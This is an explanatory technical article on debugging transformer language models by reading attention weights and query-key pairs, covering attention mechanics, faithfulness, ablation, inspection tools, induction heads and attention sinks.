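# Debugging transformers by reading query-key attention pairs: what attention weights reveal about a model's decisions and what they do not

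## What an attention weight is, and what it could be asked to explain

A transformer is the type of neural network behind today's large language models. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced it for machine translation. Its central operation is attention, which mixes information from other positions in a text into each position. The network computes the proportions of this mix, called attention weights, separately for every text. Anyone with access to a model's internals can print the weights, and people who want to know why a model gave a wrong answer often start with the largest ones, to see which words the model "looked at". Whether this helps depends on what the weights measure and what the person wants to find out.

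### From text to prediction

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary, often of about 50,000 entries. The same word can be split differently depending on what comes before it. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021), a study from the AI company Anthropic, gives the example of the name Ralph, which is a single token after a space but can split into "R" and "alph" at the start of a paragraph.

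The model first turns each token into a vector, which is a list of numbers. The original transformer used 512 numbers per token, and large models use up to tens of thousands. Each position in the text then has a running vector, called the residual stream, which passes through a stack of layers (GPT-3, from 2020, has 96). Each layer computes something from the vectors and adds the result back to them, so the final vector at each position is the starting vector plus everything the layers added.

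A transformer layer has an attention part, which moves information between positions, and a feed-forward part, or MLP, which works on each position separately. If a word early in a text affects the prediction at the end, attention carried the effect there, perhaps in several steps across several layers. Attention is therefore a sensible place to look for the source of a decision, whether or not the weights turn out to explain it.

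To make its prediction, the model multiplies the final vector at the last position by one more matrix. The result is a logit, a raw score, for every token in the vocabulary, and a function called softmax converts the logits to probabilities. A classifier does the same with a handful of labels in place of the vocabulary. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, point out a useful consequence of all this adding. The final vector is a sum, so the logits are a sum as well, with a separate direct contribution from each part of the model. (A rescaling step called layer normalisation complicates the bookkeeping.)

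### One attention head, step by step

An attention layer consists of heads that run in parallel, eight per layer in the original transformer. Each head has its own query, key, value and output matrices, written $W_Q$, $W_K$, $W_V$ and $W_O$, whose entries stay fixed after training. At each position $i$, the residual stream holds a vector $x_i$.

The head multiplies $x_i$ by $W_Q$ to get a query vector $q_i$. It multiplies the vector $x_j$ at each position $j$ by $W_K$ to get a key vector $k_j$, and by $W_V$ to get a value vector $v_j$. The head uses queries and keys only for matching, and the values contain the content it moves.

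Next comes the attention score, which measures how well a query matches a key:

$$s_{ij} = \frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d}}$$

Here $d$ is the number of entries in each query and key vector, 64 in the original model. Vaswani and colleagues divide by $\sqrt{d}$ because they suspected that large scores push the softmax into a region where gradients are very small, which slows training. If the entries of $q$ and $k$ were independent with mean 0 and variance 1, their dot product would have variance $d$, so with $d = 64$ a typical score would be around 8 in size. Dividing by $\sqrt{d}$ brings the variance back to 1.

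A model that predicts the next token must not see the tokens that come later. The head therefore applies a causal mask: it sets the score of every later position to minus infinity, which gives that position a weight of zero. It then puts the remaining scores through the softmax, which raises $e$ to the power of each score and divides by the total:

$$a_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_{m \le i} e^{s_{im}}}$$

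The results are the attention weights. Suppose the head is processing the third position of a text and its scores for the three available positions are 2, 1 and 0. The exponentials of these scores are 7.389, 2.718 and 1, and their total is 11.107, so the weights are about 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090.

Attention weights depend only on the differences between scores, so scores of 12, 11 and 10 give exactly the same weights as 2, 1 and 0. A weight can therefore change even when its own query and key do not. If the third score rises from 0 to 3 and the other two stay the same, the first weight falls from 0.665 to 0.245. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) lists this competition among the limits of its method for explaining scores, because explaining why a head attended to one position may require knowing why it did not attend to the others.

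The head then uses the weights to average the value vectors. If the three values were (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1), the weights above would give (0.755, 0.335). The head multiplies this average by $W_O$, which returns it to the dimension of the residual stream, and adds the product to the vector at position $i$. Vaswani and colleagues instead describe joining the results of all heads end to end and multiplying by one large matrix, but Elhage and colleagues show that the two descriptions are equivalent. Each head makes its addition independently of the other heads in its layer.

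Every head computes a set of attention weights for every query position. A typical model in the study by Elhage and colleagues had only two layers of 12 heads each and read at most 2,048 tokens. On a text of that length it produces about 50 million weights, so people print only the largest ones.

### Where a head looks and what it writes

Elhage and colleagues rearranged these steps in a way that most later work has adopted. Substituting the definitions of query, key and value gives

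$$s_{ij} = \frac{x_i^\top \, W_Q^\top W_K \, x_j}{\sqrt{d}} \qquad \text{and} \qquad \text{output}_i = \sum_{j \le i} a_{ij} \, W_O W_V \, x_j$$

The query and key matrices occur only in the score, and always as the product $W_Q^\top W_K$. This is the QK circuit, and it determines where the head attends. The value and output matrices occur only in the output, as the product $W_O W_V$. This is the OV circuit, which determines what the head writes once it attends somewhere. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026), a recent review, still explains attention in these terms. (Many current models use rotary position embeddings, which make the matching depend on the distance between two positions as well as on their vectors. The division of labour stays the same.)

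Running a model twice can show that the two circuits are separate. The first run records all the attention weights, and the second holds them fixed at the recorded values. In a model with attention layers and no feed-forward layers, the logits on the second run are a linear function of the input tokens (again setting layer normalisation aside), so the nonlinearity comes only from how the model computes the attention weights.

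Elhage and colleagues found that heads in one-layer models learn patterns of the form "keep … in mind", where an earlier "keep" makes "mind" more likely after "in". Such a head may also have learned "keep … at bay". Its QK circuit makes both "in" and "at" attend back to "keep", and its OV circuit turns attention to "keep" into higher logits for both "mind" and "bay". Because the two circuits are separate, the head must also favour "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind", a small bug that the researchers often saw. Someone who prints the weights for this head will find a strong link from "in" to "keep", but can't tell from it that the head is promoting "bay", since the weights depend only on the QK circuit.

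### Three questions about one pair

Kamath and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model, the text "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", and the model continued with "Sally". Suppose a debugging script reports that an attention head, with the second "Aunt" as its query position, put most of its weight on "Sally". Someone reading that report might want to learn three things from it.

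An attention weight shows exactly where a head attended on a given text, because it records a step in the head's computation. The only caveat is that the weight applies to a position, and by the middle of the stack, earlier layers have added information from elsewhere in the text to the vector at that position. *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) describes a head that put a weight of 0.87 on the word "a" when its query position was "Ivory", in "Ivory Coast". The text was about a trip to Zambia, and an earlier head had written information about Zambia into the vector at "a". A printout of the tokens would have shown only that "Ivory" attended to "a", without showing this information. When the researchers replaced "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia", the weight dropped to 0.08.

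The person may instead want to know why the head attended there. Kamath and colleagues say that attention to "Sally" is not a useful explanation of the model's answer in the Aunt Sally text, because we need to explain why the head attended to that token rather than the others. Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, attribute the difficulty to the dot product, which sums many separate interactions between two vectors into a single number. Two heads can therefore produce the same score for unrelated reasons. A head could attend to "Sally" because it is a name, because it followed the previous "Aunt", or because it is recent. Franco, Tassis and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, consider working out why each head attends where it does a crucial part of reconstructing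 how a model performs a task.

Most people who debug a model mainly want to know whether the output would have been different without the attention. The weight cannot settle this, because the head may have written something that no later layer used, that another head cancelled, or that other heads had already supplied. Knowing why the head attended to a word does not settle it either, since the explanation can be correct even if the attention made no difference to the output.

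### Ablation

The basic way to test whether part of the input or the model mattered is ablation, in which a researcher removes or neutralises that part, runs the model again and measures the change in the output. Ferrando and colleagues give the simplest version for input tokens, which deletes a token and takes the drop in the probability of the original answer as an estimate of that token's importance. *The elephant in the interpretability room* (Bastings and Filippova, 2020) describes a similar method, occlusion, which keeps the token's position but replaces its vector with zeros. Both methods need $n + 1$ runs for a text of $n$ tokens, one on the unchanged text and one for each token.

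The same idea works inside the model, where one can ablate a head by multiplying its output by zero before it reaches the residual stream. In *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) did this more than 50,000 times across 34 transformers. They wanted to test whether induction heads, which find and continue repeated sequences, were responsible for the models' growing accuracy as they read further into a text. The paper calls its evidence causal where ablations support it, and correlational where two things only appeared together.

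Ablation has its own weaknesses. Bastings and Filippova note that text with a word removed may be unlike anything in the training data, so the output can change because the input is strange, even if the missing word was unimportant. Kamath and colleagues suspect that when one head stops attending to a position, a head in a later layer sometimes compensates, which would make the first head look dispensable even if it mattered. Ablation still tests the claim that a person reading the weights wants to make, which reading the weights alone does not do.

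### Faithful and plausible explanations

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, call an explanation plausible if it convinces people, and faithful if it accurately reflects how the model reached its output. They illustrate the difference with an imaginary system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. People using it would make better decisions because they would trust the model more when the highlights looked sensible, even though the highlights would be unrelated to the model's reasoning.

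Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that a test of faithfulness should not involve human judgement, and the Aunt Sally text shows why. Any reader would pick "Sally" as the word that mattered, so a printout with "Sally" at the top would look right even if the head had no effect. A developer who is debugging a model is usually looking for cases where it relied on something no sensible person would, and an explanation that matches expectations can hide those cases.

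Testing faithfulness is harder than defining it. One common test for explanations that highlight words is a form of ablation. It erases the words that the explanation ranks highest to see whether the decision changes, or the lowest-ranked words to see whether it stays the same. According to the thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), all such tests are proxies that rest on different assumptions, and their results can vary between tasks and models. Jacovi and Goldberg expect that no method will ever be perfectly faithful, and they prefer to ask how faithful a method is, for which models and on which inputs.

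### Why people took the weights for explanations

Attention weights are never negative and add up to 1 over the inputs, so they look like shares of credit for a model's decision. *Is Attention Interpretable?* (2019) links their early use as an interpretive tool to this form. Colouring the words of a film review by weight seems to explain the model's decision, even when nobody has checked whether it does. *Attention is not Explanation* (2019), which helped start a long dispute over this reading, shows a negative review in which the word "waste" stands out, and acknowledges that it is tempting to hold that word responsible for the decision.

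Softmax makes the weights for each query in each head sum to 1, even when the text contains nothing relevant. Elhage and colleagues observed that when a head has no match, its weight often goes to a default token, usually the first, which other researchers call an attention sink. A weight of 0.665 is a share in one average within a long computation, so it doesn't mean that the token is 66.5% responsible for the answer.

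There were also good reasons to hope that attention weights could help explain a model's decisions. Translation systems that predate the transformer often attended to the words they were translating. Vaswani and colleagues suggested that self-attention "could yield more interpretable models", and showed examples of heads that seemed to follow the grammar of a sentence. The weights also require no extra computation, because the model already computes them in its forward pass, the single run from input to output. Bastings and Filippova considered this a minor advantage, since a developer can get the gradient, which measures how sensitive the output is to each input word, with one line of code and one additional backward pass, and the gradient accounts for the whole path from input to output.

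## How the top query-key pairs are printed and read

Anyone who can run a model on their own machine can print its top query-key pairs with about twenty lines of code. In outline:

```
tokens  = tokenize(prompt)
weights = run(model, tokens, keep_attention = yes)
          # weights[layer][head][i][j]: position i attends to position j

pairs = empty list
for every layer, head, query position i and key position j <= i:
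    if j is not an unwanted position:
        add (weights[layer][head][i][j], layer, head, i, j) to pairs

sort pairs by weight, largest first
for the first 20 pairs:
    print layer, head, i, tokens[i], j, tokens[j], weight
```

For the Aunt Sally text, a line of output might be "layer 14, head 3, 14 Aunt, 6 Sally, 0.71" (a made-up example). The position numbers distinguish the two occurrences of "Aunt" in that text. The unwanted positions usually include the first token, which often tops the list whatever the text is about, and sometimes the query's own position or punctuation.

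A language model predicts each token from the position before it, so the attention weights behind the answer "Sally" are in the row for the second "Aunt". It is easy to print the row for the generated "Sally" by mistake, but that row shows where the heads attended while the model was predicting the word after "Sally". Printing only the row behind the answer keeps the list short but omits earlier steps, in which other positions collected information that the last position then read.

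### How each choice changes the list

Within one row, sorting by attention score or by attention weight gives the same order, because a higher score always means a higher weight. Across rows, the two orders can differ completely, because the weights depend only on differences between scores in the same row. Yeh, Chen and colleagues (2023) point out in *AttentionViz* that adding the same vector to every key in a head changes none of its weights. The keys of a head can therefore share a large component that raises all the scores in a row without changing the weights, and a list sorted by raw score would put that head at the top.

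Scores are still useful for comparing two keys in the same row, because weights barely change once they are near 1. If a row has two positions and one leads by 5 points, its weight is 0.993. Doubling the lead to 10 raises the weight only to 0.99995. If a prompt edit widens a lead that is already this large, the change is clear in the difference between the two scores but barely visible in the weights.

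Averaging over heads shortens the list, but it can push an important pair too far down. Suppose one of 12 heads gives a name a weight of 0.9, and the other 11 give it 0.01 each. The average is 0.084, which ranks the name below a comma that every head gives 0.10. *Analyzing the Structure of Attention in a Transformer Language Model* (Vig and Belinkov, 2019) reports large differences between heads in GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers of 12 heads. Nouns received 43% of the attention in one head, against a mean of 21% over all heads. For 13 of 16 parts of speech, at least one head gave more than twice the average share. The model also doesn't use the average in its computation, since each head applies its own weights to its own value vectors.

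Another option is to rank pairs by how much the head wrote, which brings in the OV circuit. The quantity is the length of the vector that one key position contributes:

$$\lVert a_{ij} \, W_O W_V \, x_j \rVert$$

When Luger and colleagues collect examples of what a head does, they rank query-key pairs by the attention weight multiplied by the length of the vector the head would write at full weight. Suppose a head gives a comma a weight of 0.6 and a name a weight of 0.2, and their vectors have lengths 0.5 and 4. The products are 0.3 and 0.8, so the name ranks above the comma. This keeps pairs where the head attended strongly but wrote almost nothing out of the top results, though a long vector may still have no effect on the output.

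Raw attention weights from different rows aren't directly comparable, because every row sums to 1 and later rows split that total among more keys. At position 2, an even split gives each key 0.5. At position 1,000, a weight of 0.05 is fifty times the even share, yet a list sorted by raw weight ranks it far below the 0.5. Multiplying each weight by the number of available keys corrects this and turns the two values into 1 and 50. In a very long text, this can overstate a key's importance. A weight of 0.01 at position 8,000 becomes 80, although that key supplies only 1% of the weighted average of value vectors. It is safer to print both the raw and the corrected weight.

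Rescaling a row after removing unwanted positions carries a similar risk. If a head puts 0.96 of its attention on an excluded token and 0.03 on another word, rescaling turns the 0.03 into 0.75. When Vig and Belinkov rescaled rows to measure how widely heads spread their attention, they dropped every row that had put more than 90% on the excluded token.

The last choice is between one prompt and many. A single prompt is enough to see where the heads attended on that text. To describe a head in general, one needs a corpus, and Vig and Belinkov used sentences from Wikipedia, 10,000 of them for their measurements. One of their measures is the variability of a head:

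$$V = \frac{\sum_x \sum_i \sum_{j \le i} \left| a_{ij}(x) - \bar{a}_{ij} \right|}{2 \sum_x \sum_i \sum_{j \le i} a_{ij}(x)}$$

Here $a_{ij}(x)$ is the weight from position $i$ to position $j$ in sentence $x$, and $\bar{a}_{ij}$ is the average of that weight over all sentences. The result lies between 0 and 1. A head with a result near 0 attends to the same positions whatever the words are, which a single printout can't show. The words in its top pairs are just the ones that happen to be in those positions.

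### Getting the weights out of a model

The script above often fails at its second line because fast attention software does not keep the weights. Hugging Face's *Attention backends*, a guide to its Transformers library, explains that basic attention builds the full matrix of weights in memory, which is slow, while optimised versions such as FlashAttention-2 split the computation into small blocks that fit in the chip's fastest memory. These versions add each block's contribution to a running total and discard the scores, so they give the same output without storing the matrix. To get the weights, a user can load the model with the library's basic version, called "eager", or switch a loaded model to it.

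For long prompts, eager attention runs out of memory. A model with 32 layers of 32 heads computes 8,192 × 8,192 weights per head on a text of 8,192 tokens, which comes to about 69 billion, or 137 GB at two bytes each. The causal mask makes almost half of them zero, but the basic version stores the zeros too. One row is tiny in comparison. It has 8,192 weights per head and about 8.4 million over the whole model, or 17 MB. The practical solution is to run the model with the fast software, save the query vector at the position of interest and the keys at all positions, and compute that row separately. Models already keep their keys in a cache while generating text. (In models with rotary position embeddings, the saved vectors have to be the ones after the rotation.)

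Model design is now a bigger obstacle than memory. Many recent models have replaced some or all of their standard attention layers with cheaper ones. Raschka, in *LLM Architecture Gallery*, catalogues the designs of open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, up to late November 2026. What a script can print follows from how each type of layer works:

| Type of layer | How it works | What one can print | Example |
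|---|---|---|---|
| Grouped-query attention | Several heads share keys and values but have their own queries | Every weight | Granite 4.1 30B: all 64 layers, with 32 query heads for 8 sets of keys |
| Latent attention (MLA) | The model stores keys and values in a compressed form | Every weight, computed from the compressed keys | Instella-MoE: all 27 layers |
| Sliding window | A query can attend only to the most recent tokens | Weights inside the window | Marin's 535-billion-parameter model: 36 of 48 layers, 2,048 tokens |
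| Sparse selection | A small "indexer" picks some keys, and the heads attend only to those | Weights on the selected keys | Tencent's Hy4: all 78 layers, up to 2,048 keys |
| Linear attention | The layer keeps a running summary of fixed size and updates it at every token | No attention weights | Qwen3.8-27B: 48 of 64 layers |

Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, has few attention weights to print. It is a version of Kimi K3, which Raschka (2026), in *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes*, called by far the biggest open-weight model at its release in July. Of K3.1 Pro's 93 layers, 69 use a form of linear attention and have no weights to print. The other 24 use sparse selection, with at most 2,048 keys for each query. On a text of about a million tokens, the most the model can read, these layers give each query weights for only about 0.2% of the positions.

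Sparse selection and linear layers both affect how to read a list of top pairs. With sparse selection, a word may be missing because the heads gave it little weight or because the indexer never selected it, and a researcher can tell which only if the script also saves the selection. Linear layers are a bigger problem for debugging, because a word can affect the answer through them without appearing in any pair. A researcher can work out from the layer's update rule how much each earlier token contributed to a later one, but these contributions can be negative and need not sum to 1, so they don't belong in the same list as attention weights.

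Many models in Raschka's gallery have a gate that scales the attention output before the output matrix, so a head can have a weight of 0.9 on a word and still add almost nothing to the layer's output. A ranking by output size has to include the gate. Inkling 2 Mini runs its middle 12 layers three times with the same parameters, so "layer 10, head 5" refers to three different sets of attention weights on the same text.

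A downloadable model can still be hard to inspect. Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3.1-Pro* page offers a model with 2.8 trillion parameters, which would take up 2.8 terabytes at one byte each. The model also needs its own custom code, which a user may have to edit to get the attention weights. Outsiders can't download closed models, so they can't print query-key pairs for them. This rules out the most capable systems, since Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* describes the best open models as still behind the strongest proprietary ones. For closed models, outsiders depend on what the developers publish, such as the demo that Luger and colleagues released with a selection of heads from Claude 3.5 Haiku.

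### Tools for reading many pairs

The first widely used viewers drew the attention weights for one text at a time. BertViz, which Vig and Belinkov used for GPT-2, draws lines between words, with thicker lines for larger weights. It can also show every head in the model as a grid of thumbnails, or split one dot product into the products of individual query and key entries. exBERT added a search over an annotated corpus, so users could compare a word in their own sentence with similar cases.

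AttentionViz (2023) plots a head's queries and keys from many sentences as points in one picture, arranged so that a query tends to lie near the keys it attends to. Yeh and colleagues interviewed five machine-learning researchers before building it, and four wanted to use attention patterns to find anomalies in models. One hoped to catch a model that attends to the wrong thing but still gets the right answer. The interviews show that researchers want to debug models this way, but not whether it works.

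People who prefer code to pictures often use TransformerLens, a Python library started by Neel Nanda. A single call runs the model and returns its queries, keys, attention scores and weights, and other internal values. The user can also overwrite any of these values during a run to test a guess about a head.

OpenAI's Transformer Debugger takes a prompt and a behaviour and identifies which heads and other parts of the model contributed to that behaviour. It can also have a language model write a short label for a head, based on its strongest pairs. Neuronpedia, a public site for inspecting model internals, offers the same labelling method and lists recent results, such as "attends to the token 'iPhone' from the token 'Android'". These labels need checking, because several from the model Gemma 2B describe the first token attending to later words, which the causal mask makes impossible. Most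 of the listed labels are also for residual stream features, which do not attend to anything, yet these labels are as convincing as the rest.

HeadVis, which Anthropic released in May 2026, plots all of a model's attention heads by measures such as layer or average behaviour. The user picks a head at an extreme and reads its examples from a large corpus. Anthropic's internal version also lets a researcher select a pair of words and see every head ranked by the weight it gives to that pair. Luger and colleagues left that function out of the public release, along with the option to type in a new text.

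### Printing pairs without a prompt

All of these tools run a model on text. Dar, Geva and colleagues (2022), in *Analyzing Transformers in Embedding Space*, instead read pairs from the parameters alone. Each item in the vocabulary has an embedding, the vector that stands for it when it enters the model. If $e_u$ and $e_v$ are the embeddings of two items, the QK circuit of a head gives the pair the value

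$$m_{uv} = e_u^\top \, W_Q^\top W_K \, e_v$$

GPT-2 has about 50,000 vocabulary items, so each head has some 2.5 billion of these values, and one prints the pairs with the largest.

In the first layer it is clear why this could work, since the vectors there are close to embeddings. For later layers the argument needs another step. Let $E$ be the matrix with all the embeddings as its columns, and $E'$ a matrix for which $EE'$ is the identity. Inserting $EE'$ twice changes nothing, so leaving out the division by $\sqrt{d}$,

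$$x_i^\top W_Q^\top W_K \, x_j = (x_i^\top E)\,(E' \, W_Q^\top W_K \, E'^\top)\,(E^\top x_j)$$

The outer brackets measure how similar each position's vector is to every vocabulary item. The middle bracket has one value for every pair of items, so the score becomes a sum over vocabulary pairs. In practice Dar and colleagues replace $E'$ with $E^\top$, which gives the simpler formula above. They do this because, with a standard exact inverse, the top few items in a list represented the full vector badly.

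Researchers examined the 384 heads of GPT-2 medium and picked out some whose top pairs had an obvious theme, such as geography, gender or parts of words. They also used the method to see what extra training had changed. After training a smaller GPT-2 to classify film reviews, they subtracted the old parameters from the new ones and looked for the vocabulary items nearest to the difference. For the query and key matrices, among others, these were often words like "masterpiece" and "incompetence". A developer could use this method to check what a model has learned to attend to before choosing any prompts.

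The pairs show what a head could match, which may differ greatly from what it does on real text. The formula leaves out layer normalisation and biases. It also omits token positions, so the pairs can't reveal that a head always attends to the previous token. The formula describes every vector in terms of vocabulary items, but by the middle layers much of what a head matches is context that earlier layers have added. There is also less evidence for readings of query-key pairs than for readings of other parts of the model. Dar and colleagues chose their examples by hand and worked mostly with GPT-2. They compared their readings with the model's activity on 60 film reviews, but only for the feed-forward layers and the value and output matrices.

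### Previous-token and induction heads

The simplest pattern found in attention weights is the previous-token head, which attends to the position just before the query. In GPT-2 small, head 11 of layer 4 does this on almost any text, with a variability of only 0.004. Someone reading its top pairs would see adjectives paired with nouns and subjects paired with verbs, and could easily mistake it for a syntax head. Vig and Belinkov measured how much of each head's attention connected words with a direct grammatical link, such as a verb and its object, and this head scored highest of all 144, at 42%. But 42% of neighbouring tokens in their corpus have such a link, so a head can reach that score just by attending to the previous token.

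According to Olsson and colleagues, an induction head relies on a previous-token head in an earlier layer to find the sequence it continues. In the text "The cat sat on the mat. The cat", the previous-token head copies information about the first "cat" into the vector at "sat". At the second "cat", the induction head attends to "sat" because the vector there carries the information that the previous token was "cat". The induction head then raises the logit for "sat" as the next token. This takes two steps in different layers, so a model with one layer can't have induction heads.

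In a printout, the induction head's pair is the query "cat" and the key "sat". These two words don't explain the link, because the head matched the query to an earlier "cat" that is not in the pair. A reader can recognise the pattern only by looking at the token before the key.

It is also hard to prove from ordinary text that a head works this way, since the head might attend to "sat" simply because verbs often follow nouns. Olsson and colleagues therefore define induction heads by their behaviour on a random sequence of tokens that occurs twice. Random tokens have no grammar or meaning, so a head that attends to the right position and makes the right token more likely must be using the repetition. Heads vary continuously in how well they do this, but a clear group does far better than chance.

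The induction score measures this for each head as the average attention weight from the second occurrence of a token to the token that followed the first. HeadVis computes the score on ordinary text, whereas earlier work used repeated random strings. Using ordinary text shows how much a head does this in normal use, but the score then includes some attention that has other causes. The score also counts only exact repetitions, and Luger and colleagues found later heads in Claude 3.5 Haiku that match tokens that are similar but not identical.

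### A head with three jobs

Tests on many inputs support the name "induction head". A head that researchers have studied in only one task may be misnamed. For example, an early-layer head in Claude 3.5 Haiku appeared to be a line-width head in earlier research on how the model breaks text into lines of a fixed width. In that task, the head attends from one newline to the previous one and computes the line's length with help from character-counting heads in the layer before.

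Luger and colleagues opened the same head in HeadVis and read examples from the full range of the model's text. They found the newline pairs and two other kinds unrelated to line width. Claude's tokenizer splits the years from 1000 to 1999 into two tokens, so 1776 becomes "1" and "776", and the head attends from "776" back to "1". The tokenizer also splits long words, and the head often attends from the later piece to the earlier one, as from "ability" to "interpret" in "interpretability".

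Three kinds of token pair could still be one behaviour if the head's vectors for them were alike. To check, the researchers collected the head's query, key and output vectors for the pairs with the largest output. They then applied principal component analysis, which finds the few directions along which a set of vectors varies most. In all three sets, the years, split words and newlines formed separate clusters. The researchers treat this method as a way to generate hypotheses, since vectors can differ in ways that do not affect the attention score. But most of the examples they read also fitted one of the three behaviours, and they are fairly confident that the head does several unrelated things. A more direct test, which nobody has yet done, would be to split the head into three, one for each behaviour, and show that together they reproduce the original.

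The top pairs showed "776" attending to "1". In the examples checked, a method that breaks the attention score into its causes matched a feature for the token "1" with a feature for the particular three digits that followed. Both results suggested a rule that covers every year from 1000 to 1999, so the behaviour on years looked fully understood.

The researchers then kept one prompt fixed and changed only the year. The head attended strongly for years from 1000 to 1986, but not for later ones. Neither the attention patterns nor the breakdown of individual scores had revealed this limit. Every example the researchers had looked at was correct, and correct examples don't show where a behaviour stops. Luger and colleagues do not explain why the limit falls at 1986.

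They report that a head's behaviour across all kinds of text rarely matches what a narrow task suggests, so a name given to a head on the basis of one prompt can mislead a developer on the next. A developer who knew this head from the line-breaking study, and then saw it near the top of a list for a question about the American Revolution, might look for a formatting problem. Someone who had labelled it a year head would be just as wrong about a text set in 1990. Changing one token at a time and printing the weight again, as the researchers did with the years, is an easy way to find such mistakes.

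## Why the first token often tops the list

Unless a script excludes the first token, this attention sink will usually be the key on most lines of the list. In the Aunt Sally text, the first token is either the word "I" or the start marker that many models put before every text. Its frequent appearance on the list doesn't mean that the answer "Sally" depended on it.

Xiao, Tian and colleagues (2023) named the phenomenon in *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks*. They wanted models to process endless text with limited memory, and the obvious way was to keep keys and values only for the most recent tokens. This failed as soon as the first tokens dropped out of memory. The researchers measured the failure by perplexity, which is 5 if a model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among five equally likely tokens. On a book of 65,000 tokens, Llama-2-13B had a perplexity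 of 5,158 with only the latest 1,024 tokens in memory, but 5.40 with the first four tokens and the latest 1,020. To test whether the content of the opening words mattered, the researchers replaced those four tokens with line breaks. The perplexity was still only 5.60, so the model needed tokens in those positions but hardly depended on which tokens they were.

*What Does BERT Look At?* (Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues, 2019) had already found a similar pattern in BERT, an older transformer that reads a text in both directions at once. BERT's input has a separator token after each passage. Over half of the attention in layers 6 to 10 went to separators, although an even split would have given the two separators in a typical input about 1/64 between them. When a separator was the query, over 90% of the attention went to the separators themselves. This is evidence against the explanation that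 separators collect a summary of the passage for other heads to read, because heads should then attend broadly over the passage when the separator is the query.

Clark and colleagues suggested instead that attention to a separator is a "no-op", an operation that does nothing. One head linked direct objects to their verbs with 87% accuracy, but for words that were not nouns, it mostly attended to the separator. The researchers also computed how much small changes to each attention weight would affect BERT's loss (its prediction error). From layer 5 onwards, where attention to the separator becomes high, changes to those weights would have very little effect. Many of the largest weights in a printout from BERT could therefore change a little with almost no effect on the output.

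### How a head can attend and add almost nothing

A head with no match in the text still has to attend somewhere, but it can add very little to the residual stream by attending mostly to a token with a very short value vector. Suppose the first token's value vector has length 0.1 and the other tokens' value vectors have length 4. If a head puts 0.95 of its attention on the first token and spreads the other 0.05 over the rest, the weighted average of the value vectors has length at most 0.295. If it put the 0.95 on an ordinary word instead, the length would be close to 4.

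Gu, Pang and colleagues (2024) found in *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* that the first token in Llama 3 8B has much shorter value vectors than other tokens. Its keys are short too, which by itself would lower its attention scores. The scores are still high because a dot product also depends on angle, and the first token's keys point in nearly the same direction as most queries.

They also trained small models to test whether the short value vector matters, and found that heads learned to put their spare attention wherever it had the least effect. They counted a head as having a sink on a position if it gave that position an average weight above 0.3. When they gave every head an extra key with a value vector fixed at zero, 73% of heads had a sink on the extra key and none had one on the first token. They then lengthened the fixed value vector, so that attending to the extra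 key would add something to the output. At the greatest length in one series, only 1.5% of heads had a sink on the extra key, and 26% had one on the first token.

*Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) shows a head in the first layer of Gemma 7B that attends sharply to the previous token if it is an apostrophe and otherwise attends to the start marker. In the paper's example, the apostrophe has the longest value vector and the start marker has the shortest, so the head writes a lot when it attends to the apostrophe and very little when it attends to the start marker.

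The first position is a convenient sink because every later position can attend to it. It also has no earlier tokens to attend to, so its vector doesn't depend on the rest of the text. The token's meaning matters little. Gu and colleagues fed random tokens to Llama 3 8B and still found sinks in 91% of heads, compared with 99% on ordinary text. When they repeated a single token throughout, the figure fell to zero because every position had the same vector as the first, so the attention spread out among them.

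### Very large activations

In many models, the residual stream at the first token contains a few numbers that are 1,000 to 10,000 times the typical size. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (Sun, Canziani and colleagues, 2026) traces how these massive activations arise in the Llama and Qwen models and help create an attention sink. One or two early layers add them, usually in the feed-forward part. Later layers only add to the residual stream, so the activations stay there until a layer near the end cancels them. In Llama 2 7B, 31,887 of the 32,000 vocabulary items produce them when placed first, and few do so anywhere else.

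Before each attention layer, the model rescales every vector to a standard length. At the first token, a few huge entries account for nearly all of the length, so rescaling shrinks everything else almost to zero. This leaves nearly the same vector, and so nearly the same key, in every text. During training, a head can learn to produce queries that match this key, so that its attention goes to the first token unless another key matches better.

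Removing the massive activations weakens the sink in some models. *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a single number in the first token's vector that controls these activations in LLaMA-3.2-1B. Changing that number made them disappear, and the first token's share of attention in the next layer fell from 0.89 to about 0.46, which is still a large share for one token.

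Sinks can also form without massive activations. Sun and colleagues trained versions of a 7-billion-parameter model, changing one design choice at a time. Adding a rescaling step at the end of each block cut the largest activation from 3,818 to 520, but the share of heads with a sink only fell from 46.0% to 44.7%. Replacing the rescaling with a different function cut the largest activation to 153 and raised the share to 61%. These results rule out massive activations as a general requirement, though they may still be a precursor in Llama-2-7B. *The Structural Origin of Attention Sink* (2026) calls the large vector a critical precursor of the sink in that model because both appear suddenly around layer 2. *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2* (2026) similarly reports that other models form sinks without one or another of the components that produce the sink in GPT-2.

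### What the sinks are for

Gu and colleagues found that sinks emerged between steps 1,000 and 2,000 of a 20,000-step training run in a model with about 60 million parameters. By the end, 18% of heads had one. To test whether the sum-to-1 rule was responsible, they replaced softmax with a sigmoid, which turns each score into a weight between 0 and 1 regardless of the others. Only 0.4% of heads then had a sink, and the model predicted text slightly better. When they rescaled the sigmoid weights to sum to 1, 30% of heads had a sink. In models with a billion parameters, the sigmoid reduced the share of heads with a sink from 45% to 2.5%, but predictions were slightly worse. The sum-to-1 rule therefore explains much of why sinks form.

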